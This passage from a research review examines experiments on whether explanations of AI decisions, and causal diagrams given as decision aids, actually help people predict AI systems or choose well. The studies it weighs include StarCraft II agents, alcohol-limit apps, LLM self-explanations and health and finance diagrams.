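Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause that expressed an opinion, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activity had changed, scoring 0.79 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted the one word that expressed an opinion, SHAP scored 0.52. It was therefore much better at detecting something present than something missing. This is a problem when explaining refusals, since people often want to know what their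 application lacked.

### Correct explanations that nobody can use

An explanation can pass all these tests without being useful. The small network above is a perfectly faithful description of itself, and so is a printout of every weight in a language model, but few people could learn anything from either. The algorithm with B₁ and B₂ is better because it leaves out most of the detail, but interchange accuracy does not measure this advantage. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a measure of how consistently an abstraction predicts interventions, but acknowledges that such a measure cannot determine which valid abstractions are also good explanations.

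Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation has to suit the recipient's goals, limitations and background knowledge. A researcher who wants to repair a network may need to know which direction in which layer controls the answer. The same information would be useless to a refused loan applicant, even if many interventions had confirmed it. "Your balance was $5,000 too low" leaves out nearly everything about the computation, but the applicant can understand it and may be able to act on it.

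## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict an AI system

In their study of StarCraft II, Madumal and colleagues used task prediction to test whether their fitted causal model could predict what the agent would do, and then whether people who had read explanations from that model could.

### From a causal graph to an answer

Their explanations come from an action influence model, which is a structural causal model with an action attached to each arrow. A variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it. In StarCraft II, the size of the army depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains marines:

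army size = F(depots, barracks), if the action is "train marines"

The researchers drew the arrows by hand. As the agent trained, each recorded step updated only the equations for the action the agent took in that step.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the agent's rewards. More depots allow a bigger army, and a bigger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. In a large graph, the whole chain would overwhelm a reader, so the program keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the goals, and the variables immediately before the goals. The depot's chain is short enough that the program keeps all of it.

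In the earlier example, a player asks why the agent didn't build barracks, and the program compares two chains to answer. The agent has two barracks and 22 army units, but only one depot. The program works out the state in which barracks would have been the better choice, which differs only in having three depots. It then discards everything the two states share and puts the rest into a template.

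The resulting answer, that more depots are desirable, omits the numbers one and three. A player therefore doesn't learn how many depots the agent needs before it will build barracks, which would be the most useful thing to know for predicting the agent's next move.

To test the model, the researchers had a program predict the agent's actions from the equations. The program finds the variable with the largest gap between its current value and the value its equation predicts, then chooses the action attached to that equation. This assumes that the agent will act where it can make the most difference. The method chose the right action 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57 per cent of the time in BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot learns to walk on two legs. The robot's actions are continuous quantities, which the model can't handle accurately. The StarCraft agent had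 only four actions, so if it used one of them most of the time, always guessing that action would also score well.

### What people learned from the explanations

For the experiment with people, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 participants online and divided them equally into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. Three of the groups could also ask why the agent had taken an action, or why it had not taken another:

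- One group got the causal explanations described above.
- Another got a more detailed version, with a graph that also included the smaller actions that make up each main action.
- A third got explanations based on relevant variables, which stated that an action was likely to increase a particular quantity.

Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They got two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer, so the maximum score was 16.

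| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The detailed causal group did not differ significantly from any other group, so the extra detail had no clear benefit. Few people chose "I don't know". The causal group averaged about 5.5 correct answers out of 8, and the group with no explanation averaged about 4.2.

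Participants also rated the explanations. The causal group gave significantly higher ratings than the relevant-variable group for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but not for how well the explanations helped them understand the agent. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If the agent played badly, a good explanation should not have increased trust.

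The experiment is good evidence that the causal explanations helped, but it can't show which part of them did. People saw the text together with a picture of the relevant part of the graph, so we can't separate the effects of the two. A diagram alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the relevant-variable group also saw one. But the causal explanations stated the agent's goal as well as the effect of its action, and knowing the goal might be enough to predict the agent's moves better, even without a causal chain.

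The equations describe only the game, so it is also unclear whether participants learned anything about the agent. A later paper from the same team, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges this limitation. An experiment could test whether people learned about the agent by giving it a bad habit, such as building barracks far too early. People who had learned only what makes a good move would then predict the wrong action.

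### A follow-up with three scenarios

The later paper began with how people explain a game agent. Thirty participants wrote 240 explanations, and most referred to a future action that the current one would make possible. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm allows ice to form, and the ice causes an accident the next day.

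The team therefore developed distal explanations, which add the next important action. For example, a distal explanation of training marines is that the army has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that more marines will enable an attack. Unlike the earlier explanation of the barracks, it includes a number that people can use to make predictions.

The new method also trains a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the state of the game, to imitate the agent's choices. Its explanations include only variables that appear in both the tree and the causal chain. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the agent's action, with the older method using the best version of its equations.

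| Environment | Action influence model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The improvement is large in several environments. This suggests that a model of the environment leaves out much of what determines an agent's choices, even when the agent is well trained.

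The team then tested both kinds of explanation on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In one, the agent attacked an enemy base, as in the first study. In another, it rescued a missing unit, and in the third, it built structures with the participant. Everyone saw all three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation or none, and answered four questions about each scenario.

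| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a base | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

When the agent attacked a base, the causal explanations raised the share of correct answers by 15 percentage points, about the same gain as in the first study. This gain was significant in a test that treats all the answers as independent (p = 0.019), although each person gave four of them, but not in a test that compares people's scores (p = 0.056). In the other two scenarios, the causal explanations had no significant benefit. These results support the original finding only weakly. With only 30 participants for each combination of scenario and explanation, a real effect of moderate size could easily have gone undetected.

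Participants did significantly better with distal explanations than with no explanation in every scenario, but better than with causal explanations only when they built something together with the agent. In that scenario, they also had to choose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's, and an explanation that names the next action may nearly give away the answer. They rated distal explanations higher than causal ones on all four measures there, so their ratings matched their performance.

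### "Because" and "if only"

Psychologists have studied a much simpler kind of explanation, one sentence about one decision. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested such sentences with 127 people and an imaginary phone app called SafeLimit. The app used a standard formula to decide whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Its inputs were the person's weight and sex, how much they had drunk and for how long, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

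One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units of alcohol instead of four. A second group read what the researchers call causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." A control group read only that John was over the limit.

In these experiments, a "causal" explanation is a sentence with the word "because". It does not describe how the inputs affect one another, and the researchers did not draw a causal graph. They produced the counterfactuals by changing one input in small steps until the app's decision changed, leaving the other inputs alone, and did not use a structural causal model. The experiments therefore compare two ways of wording an explanation and are not evidence about causal models.

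Participants predicted the app's decision for 40 people, and after each answer they saw the correct decision with its explanation. They then predicted 40 more without any feedback. The table combines results from both parts. The satisfaction and trust scores are sums of ratings on several questions.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
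| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but the difference was fewer than two extra correct answers in every 40. The "because" group did not differ significantly from either. The two kinds of explanation helped people about equally, but the gap between them was much larger for satisfaction and trust, where people clearly preferred counterfactuals. They rated "because" sentences slightly below no explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

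One likely reason for the low ratings is that "because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen. The counterfactual adds the fact that three units would have been few enough. The comparison therefore tests the amount of information as well as the wording. Given the extra information, one might have expected counterfactuals to improve predictions more than they did.

The type of input mattered more than the type of explanation. Between the first 40 cases and the last 40, people improved at using sex and stomach fullness, which each had two possible values. They did not improve at using weight, drinking time or units of alcohol, whichever explanations they had read. Accuracy tended to be lower for inputs with more possible values, and drinking time had 60. This is discouraging for explaining loan decisions, because salaries and bank balances can take thousands of values.

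### Familiar subjects and wrong decisions

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, made the two kinds of explanation more similar in content across four experiments with 731 people in total. A counterfactual might be that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and the matching causal explanation was that she was under the limit because she had drunk little. Neither explanation specifies the limit.

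The researchers also tested whether people need to be familiar with the subject. Half the participants saw the alcohol app, while the others saw an app that decided whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app used the same cases and logic with new labels, so units of alcohol became pH and drinking time became exposure time. Few people would have had any expectations about its answers.

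Participants first saw 16 decisions and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then considered 16 new cases without seeing the AI's decision. In two experiments they predicted what the AI would decide, and in the other two they imagined that the case was about themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the AI. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

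| AI's decisions | People's task | Alcohol | Chemicals | Effect of explanation type on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Predict the AI | 66% | 56% | None found |
| Correct | Make their own decision | 63% | 57% | Counterfactuals better |
| Wrong | Predict the AI | 42% | 52% | None found |
| Wrong | Make their own decision | 43% | 53% | None found |

In the first experiment, people judged counterfactuals more helpful than "because" sentences, but predicted the AI's behavior equally well after reading either. This gap between preference and accuracy appeared again even though people now rated each explanation as they read it, instead of giving an overall opinion at the end.

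Counterfactuals improved people's own decisions. Celar and Byrne suggest this is because people normally use counterfactual thoughts to plan what to do. After a bad exam, for example, thinking "I would have passed if I had studied more" can lead someone to plan to study. Their explanation is plausible, but the effect was modest and uneven. Counterfactuals helped with eight of the 16 cases, while "because" sentences did better on six.

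The results also depended on whether the decision was good or bad news. Counterfactuals worked better when people were under the limit, and "because" sentences worked better when they were over it. In both situations, the better explanation mentioned being over the limit, so the mention of danger may have helped, and not the grammar of the sentence. A bank would need to be careful in applying the overall result to refusal letters, since they explain bad outcomes, where "because" had the advantage.

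The researchers made every decision wrong by reversing it, and they changed the explanations to match, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. People judged these explanations unhelpful for alcohol, where they could see the mistake, but less unhelpful for chemicals. Counterfactual explanations no longer had an advantage in ratings or accuracy.

When the AI was always wrong, people's predictions about alcohol were worse than guessing. They had just seen 16 reversed decisions, but they seem to have relied on what they already knew about alcohol instead of what the app had done. They were also more confident about alcohol than about chemicals, although their predictions were less accurate. An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case, but it shows a general weakness of prediction tests. On a familiar subject, people can score well because they know the right answer, even if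 they have learned nothing about the system. That knowledge misleads them when the system makes a mistake, which is when they most need to understand it.

*How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) found that explanations about how the future could turn out differently helped people as much as explanations about how the past could have gone differently, and satisfied them equally. For a refused applicant, "if you save $5,000 more, the bank will approve the loan" should then work as well as "if you had saved $5,000 more, the bank would have approved it". Accuracy also differed between reasoning from causes to effects and from effects to causes, so a single prediction task may not fully measure what someone has understood.

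Other experiments in Dai's thesis suggest why preference and accuracy can diverge. People preferred explanations that gave them something to control, such as a treatable disease rather than an untreatable one. Wanting control is sensible, but being treatable does not make a disease a more likely cause of the symptoms. In scenarios with risky choices, a counterfactual explanation led people to switch to an unusual option that an AI had proposed. An explanation can therefore change what people do whether or not it improves their understanding.

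### Comparisons with feature attributions

None of these experiments compares a causal explanation with a feature attribution. Many studies compare one new explanation with none. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, randomly assigned 70 people to see either explanations of a game agent's failures or no explanation. This design can show whether an explanation helps, but not whether a simpler one would have helped as much.

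*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 236 participants and an AI that predicts house prices. One group got no explanation, and another got an importance score for each feature. A third got a single counterfactual, such as a slightly larger house for which the AI would have predicted a higher price. The fourth got interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature instead of a single value.

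After working with the AI, participants estimated the prices it would predict for new houses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, so neither the importance scores nor either kind of counterfactual measurably improved people's predictions.

Interval counterfactuals did affect two other tasks. When people could see the AI's prediction, those with intervals estimated the true price more accurately than those with no explanation. They were also more likely to let the AI make the estimate for them, unless the researchers hid some of the features. Röber and colleagues interpret the better estimates as a sign of understanding, but the intervals may have increased trust without improving understanding. Anyone who moved their estimate closer to the AI's would have done better if the AI was usually closer to the truth, and people did tend to make larger errors when they relied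 on themselves. This would also fit the lack of any effect on predicting the AI.

Intervals did significantly better than no explanation, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the results do not support the researchers' description of intervals as superior to the other explanations. Earlier results on single counterfactuals conflict. Röber and colleagues list five studies in which single counterfactuals improved people's performance and three in which they did not, and the experiment by Warren and colleagues is on both lists.

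The house-price study compares counterfactuals, not causal models, with feature importance. Its counterfactuals come from searching for a similar house on the other side of a price threshold, so they contain no information about whether adding a bathroom would also change the house's energy efficiency. A direct test would give one group a causal graph and another SHAP scores for the same system, as the interface study *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) did.

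Which explanation performs best in such a comparison could depend on the prediction task. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output for a given case, from counterfactual simulation, in which they change a case to get a different output. In the loan example, forward simulation means predicting whether the bank will approve someone with $28,000 in savings, while counterfactual simulation means finding a balance that would lead to approval. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people found counterfactual tasks slower, harder and more error-prone. A refused applicant needs to solve the counterfactual task, so researchers who tested only forward simulation could easily recommend the wrong explanation for that applicant.

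People may also use the same scores in different ways. Given the loan applicant's scores from earlier examples, 15,000 for salary and 35,000 for balance, one reader might add them up, while another might guess from the larger one alone. Recent experiments had shown that people struggle to use explanations effectively, so *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied the strategies people use to predict an AI's decisions from feature importance, from feature attributions or without an explanation. If these strategies differ widely, a group's average accuracy can hide the fact that an explanation works well for people who know how to read it.

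### Self-driving cars

Passengers have an obvious reason to want to predict what a self-driving car will do, but research on explanations of these cars often measures which explanations people like. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a program that generates causal explanations of a car's behaviour. The paper compares these with explanations written by people, and measures trust and preference. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), one set of participants explained what a car did and another judged the explanations. Some explanations were about the car's purpose, such as reaching an exit, and others were about the mechanism or what could have happened instead.

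These studies can help designers write explanations that sound natural, but passengers might like an explanation about purpose and still be unable to predict whether the car will brake at the next junction.

*ACTER* (2024) tested whether counterfactual explanations help non-experts diagnose and correct an agent's failures. Participants saw a simulated car crash on a highway and an explanation of how different earlier actions could have avoided it. The explanations did not improve their performance on either task. This may be because a crash develops over many steps, and one alternative sequence of actions shows how to avoid that crash but not which general fault in the agent led to it.

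### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these usually read well. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked how the model would answer a related question. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the related one whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it.

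Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. A gain this small could easily be due to chance. The change in accuracy also varied with the kind of question, from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's predictions, but the increase in confidence is much clearer.

Participants' written comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one participant read in an explanation that a national programme provides free or cheap school lunches, and used this to predict the answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led people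 to abandon a correct prediction.

Hong and Roth also had language models do the same task. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The models' results cover more questions than the people's, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But on the questions that people answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing.

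Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), for example, uses them to repeat Celar and Byrne's first experiment. Such tests are cheap and can cover thousands of cases, but an explanation method that helps a language model predict a system may do little to help a person predict it.

Despite this reservation, AI predictors can show which explanations contain useful information. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used an AI predictor to compare feature attributions with language models' own explanations. Three models answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia, and the predictor had to predict each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how much each explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

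| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| An attribution rewritten in more fluent language | 2 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |

A feature attribution could therefore be quite useful if it pointed to a whole sentence, but almost useless if it pointed to a single word. Rewriting attributions to sound more natural did little to make them more useful. This fits the results with people, where the most appealing explanation was not always the most informative.

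The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Reading the reasoning of one model, Llama, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by about 18 points. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer questions about it. Only about 6 points reflect something particular to Llama. As with the StarCraft agent, better predictions can come from learning more about the task rather than the system.

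Training a model to explain itself does not necessarily make its explanations useful for predicting its behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested language models' explanations before and after this training, with five AI predictors of different strengths. The original explanations did not help. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models confidently gave specific examples of what would have changed their answers, but these examples were often wrong. A strong predictor that could already guess well from the conversation did worse when it relied on them.

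### Confidence without understanding

High ratings from users are therefore poor evidence that an explanation works. Small studies of causal interfaces often rely on such ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants rated causal graphs of game agents highly for helping them understand. Many methods have had no user testing at all. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21 per cent included any test with users.

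In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, an app advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Users who saw explanations in the form of contrasting rules reported understanding the app better than users who saw none. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

*Credit where credit is due* (2025), from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, similarly found that participants who got more information about how a credit algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions, but judged them worse on average. This may be because the information led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rules instead of asking whether the rules were sensible. A refused loan applicant who reads that the bank adds salary to five times savings might check that the total is 200,000 and accept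 the decision without asking why savings should count for so much.

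## Experiments on causal diagrams as aids to decisions

In another group of experiments, researchers give people a correct causal diagram of a subject, such as body weight or retirement savings, and ask them to choose what someone should do. The diagrams show the causes of real-world outcomes, as the graphs from causal discovery algorithms do, but the researchers drew these diagrams from published guidance. They don't explain an AI system's behaviour, because no AI system makes a decision in these experiments.

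The task in these experiments partly resembles using an explanation of a learned system. A refused loan applicant who sees a graph with arrows from salary and balance to the decision has to read the arrows, relate them to their own life and pick an action. The participants had to do much the same for an imaginary person. If people struggle with a diagram of what affects body weight, they will probably struggle with one of what affects a credit decision. But the experiments didn't include a system for participants to predict, so they can't show whether diagrams help people understand or predict one.

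Researchers who develop causal discovery algorithms rarely study how people use the results. Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg (2023), in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, reviewed 234 papers on such algorithms from five major AI conferences between 2000 and 2022. Of the papers, 58 per cent tested only how accurately the algorithm recovered the causal graph. None tested whether a person could use the graph for a task, such as finding the right thing to change.

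### A correct diagram and a worse choice

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked people to advise Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid the weight gain that is common in the first year. She also wants to have fun, make friends and leave time for studying. Participants had to choose the one thing she should do:

- go for a 30-minute walk every weekend
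- maintain a healthy diet
- avoid spending time with friends
- watch less TV

The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it is the most direct cause of weight change. They randomly assigned 1,718 people to three groups. One group saw only the question, another also read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and the third saw the same information as a diagram.

| Information | Healthy diet (correct) | Weekend walk | Avoid friends | Less TV |
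|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Causal text | 82.7% | 14.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Causal diagram | 80.1% | 14.5% | 4.4% | 1.0% |

Both the text and the diagram made people significantly less accurate, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 567 new people, accuracy was 89.1 per cent with no information, 81.3 per cent with text and 77.4 per cent with a diagram, so the drop in accuracy is a reliable result for this question.

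Nearly all the additional mistakes were choices of the weekend walk or avoiding friends, both of which the diagram partly supported. It showed physical activity as a cause of weight change, and Jane's social life as an indirect cause. Watching less TV, which matched nothing in the diagram, became no more popular. The diagram therefore seems to have given people true reasons to choose weaker options. Some of them may not have noticed that one short walk a week was less activity than the diagram recommended.

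### Does experience explain the difference?

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the diagram had interfered with what people already believed about weight, so they tried a less familiar subject, type 2 diabetes. In this question, Bob has recently learned that he has the disease and wants to control it without insulin. He is about to meet friends at a fast-food restaurant. The correct advice was to order a grilled chicken salad and invite the friends on a bike ride, which combines diet and exercise. The other options were to walk to dinner, have a chicken sandwich instead of a hamburger, or do what he usually does.

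Among people without diabetes, the diagram raised accuracy from 69.9 to 86.6 per cent. The experiment included only 23 people with type 2 diabetes. Eight of the 13 who saw no diagram answered correctly, compared with five of the 10 who saw one. This difference was not significant (p = 0.69), and one more correct answer in the diagram group would have almost eliminated it. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that people with experience of the disease did worse with the diagram, and later work often repeats this.

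A later experiment in the same paper used a different diabetes question and included 19 people with the disease. All seven who saw no causal information answered correctly, compared with five of the 12 who saw it as text or a diagram. The difference was statistically significant, but Zheng and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and groups this small provide weak evidence.

In *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2020) found that diagrams had no significant effect on the choices of about 100 people with type 2 diabetes. Among people without diabetes, diagrams reduced accuracy from 74.8 to 60.1 per cent in one experiment and from 72.1 to 58.6 per cent in another. Diagrams had the opposite effect on Bob's question. Neither the people who answered that question nor those without diabetes had personal experience of the disease, so experience can't explain both results.

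A more likely explanation is that the diagrams differed. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the diabetes diagram simpler than the one about weight, and the correct answer combined two of the causes it showed. Kleinberg and Marsh used two diagrams, with up to six factors each, for five questions, so each diagram contained information that a particular question did not require.

Answers to a question about money also count against the idea that personal experience is what matters. In the question, James is close to retirement and wants to reduce the risk in his savings. The correct answer was to sell some of his stock and put the money in a savings account. Without causal information, 70.3 per cent of people chose it, compared with only 58.0 per cent of those given causal information as text or a diagram. This difference did not depend significantly on whether people had made investment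 decisions for their own retirement, or on how much they thought they knew about personal finance.

The same participants could read causal diagrams when the subject was imaginary. From one diagram, 92 per cent worked out which switches would make a conveyor belt run fastest. Accuracy across three such puzzles was about 80 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the questions about diabetes and retirement. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have trouble combining a diagram with what they know. But the puzzles were also easier because their answers named items in the diagram, such as the red switch. To help James, people had to recognise that moving money into a savings account would make his portfolio less volatile. A loan applicant makes a similar judgement when deciding whether selling a car counts as raising their balance.

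### Confidence and self-testing

When they repeated the questions about Jane and Bob, Zheng and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their answers.

| Question | Information | Correct | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | None | 89.1% | 82.6% |
| Body weight | Text | 81.3% | 73.6% |
| Body weight | Diagram | 77.4% | 69.5% |
| Diabetes (people without it) | None | 66.9% | 41.7% |
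| Diabetes (people without it) | Diagram | 86.6% | 68.8% |

Confidence and accuracy moved in the same direction, which is more encouraging than the experiments in which GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Zheng and colleagues think that causal information unsettles people who have experience of a subject and reassures those who don't. However, they compared two questions with different diagrams, not experienced and inexperienced people on the same question. Confidence may instead have depended on how clearly each diagram pointed to one answer.

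Kleinberg and Marsh tested whether people use a diagram better after they discover gaps in their knowledge. They asked some participants to explain in detail how diabetes develops and how lifestyle and treatment control it. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than before. Those without diabetes who then saw a diagram chose correctly 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for people who had only listed facts about the disease. A quiz with 24 true-or-false questions had a similar effect, with 71.8 per cent of choices correct after it and 58.6 per cent without it.

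These exercises removed the harm but did not make the diagrams useful. People who did the same exercises without a diagram were just as accurate, at 71.2 and 72.7 per cent. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that people may have used the diagram to fill gaps in their knowledge, or may have felt able to answer without it and ignored it. Response times give some support to the second possibility. In the quiz experiment, people who had not taken the quiz spent significantly longer on the questions when they had a diagram, while those who had taken it did not.

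### Small diagrams and extra information

Smaller diagrams should help if surplus information is the problem. Kleinberg and Marsh (2021), in *It's Complicated*, tested this with a complex diagram of the causes of body weight, adapted from a British government map of obesity that has more than 100 variables. Some participants saw this diagram with every question, while others saw a simple diagram with only the two to four variables that led to the correct answer for that question. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the complex diagram but highlighted the relevant variables and arrows in orange.

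| Experiment | No diagram | Complex diagram | Simple or highlighted diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple diagrams (263 people) | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% |
| Highlighted paths (253 people) | 65.4% | 61.5% | 75.7% |

The simple diagrams were significantly better than either alternative. Highlighting was significantly better than the plain complex diagram, but its advantage over no diagram could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

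The same two researchers later extended these tests to 12 everyday topics, such as buying a house, choosing a college and raising money for charity. Accuracy was 59.0 per cent with no diagram, 60.4 per cent with a diagram of 12 variables and 72.5 per cent with a simple one. Highlighting also improved accuracy, and this time the gain over no diagram was significant.

The researchers then added just two variables and two arrows to each simple diagram. Accuracy fell from 74.6 to 63.3 per cent, and the lower figure was not significantly different from accuracy with the full diagram or with no diagram. The added information was true and had been chosen to help rule out a wrong answer, but it may have had the opposite effect by drawing attention to that answer.

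Korshakova and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more slowly as diagrams grew. They tested diagrams of six sizes on 598 people, with questions on eight topics. One was about Jay, who runs a start-up, works more than 60 hours a week and neglects his family. The best answer was to hire more employees and delegate technical work.

| Variables in the diagram | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
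| Correct answers | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

Every arrow in these diagrams was positive, and the larger versions added more causes of the goal or longer chains leading to it. The number of variables may therefore matter less than what the extra ones make people think about. Every group in this experiment had a diagram, so the results can't show whether even the largest diagrams were better than no diagram.

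In a second experiment with 797 people, Korshakova and colleagues compared diagrams with and without a feedback loop. In Jay's diagram, staying focused improved time management, and better time management made it easier to stay focused. Accuracy was 74 per cent with a loop and 69 per cent without one. They suggest that loops lead people to think about the system as a whole. This result is a problem for standard causal graphs, which cannot contain loops.

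### What a small diagram leaves out

Simple diagrams were successful, but somebody has to know the best answer before drawing one, because the diagram contains only the causes that lead to that answer. If a bank's program calculated that saving another $5,000 was the easiest way for a refused applicant to get a loan, it could draw an arrow from balance to approval, but the bank could also just tell the applicant to save another $5,000. None of these experiments included a group that received such advice in a sentence, so they don't show that the diagram adds anything to the advice.

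Small diagrams can also lead people to an answer they would not otherwise have considered. One question from Kleinberg and Marsh concerned Daniel, who is overweight and likes to watch TV and try new recipes at weekends. The simple diagram showed a causal chain from seeing food advertisements to diet to weight. Two of the possible answers were to add vegetables to the recipes, which acts on the direct cause, and to fast-forward through the commercials, which acts on the root cause.

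| Diagram | Add vegetables | Skip the commercials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Complex | 84.6% | 12.1% |
| Simple | 44.3% | 54.5% |

More than half the participants who saw the simple diagram recommended skipping the commercials, which almost nobody chose without it. The researchers did not count either answer as the only correct one, but most dieticians would surely start with the vegetables. The diagram was true, but it left out every other influence on diet, which made advertisements look much more important than they are. A lender could use the same effect to draw applicants' attention to their savings and away from a questionable rule.

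Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022), in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, found that people trusted a causal diagram less if it omitted causes they expected to see. Omitting less well-known causes raised their ratings, and shortening a causal path did not lower them. The best diagram for making a decision may therefore not be the one people trust most. For example, an applicant who sees only an arrow from balance to approval may wonder why the bank ignored their salary, even if saving more is the best thing they can do.

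### How people combine a diagram with what they know

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked people to describe how they made their choices. Each of the 337 participants answered four questions, one on body weight, one on retirement savings and two on diabetes. Each question came with no causal information, a text or a diagram, chosen at random. Both the text and the diagram again made people significantly less accurate. Participants answered correctly 61.6 per cent of the time with no causal information, 53.5 per cent with a text and 50.1 per cent with a diagram.

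The written answers show that people did use the information. When they had a text or diagram, they mentioned the information more often and their own knowledge and experience less often. But people in every group also considered things that no diagram covered. One participant rejected a healthy diet as the hardest option because it takes effort every day, while another called it one of the easier ones. A third avoided an answer involving medication because they felt people already take too much.

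These are sensible things to consider when giving advice. As with recourse, a causal diagram shows what would work, but not how difficult or unpleasant it would be.

Other answers conflicted with the causal information. One participant thought that spreading money over many investments would increase risk, because the changing prices would be harder to track. An arrow from diversification to lower risk contradicts this belief but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. The participant would need to know that gains on some investments tend to offset losses on others.

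Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues also looked for links between people's reasoning and their accuracy. With no causal information, people who mentioned prior knowledge, experience or the feasibility of an action were more likely to be right. People who said that a text partly matched their beliefs did worse than others, while those who said it did not match at all did better. With a diagram, people who relied entirely on the information provided were more accurate, and no other kind of reasoning significantly predicted accuracy.

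The researchers suggest that people struggle most when they have to reconcile new information with beliefs that partly agree with it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The effect of a partial match appeared only with text. People described their reasoning after choosing, so they may have been justifying an answer they reached in another way. The researchers also developed their categories from the answers they then analysed, and they describe the study as exploratory.

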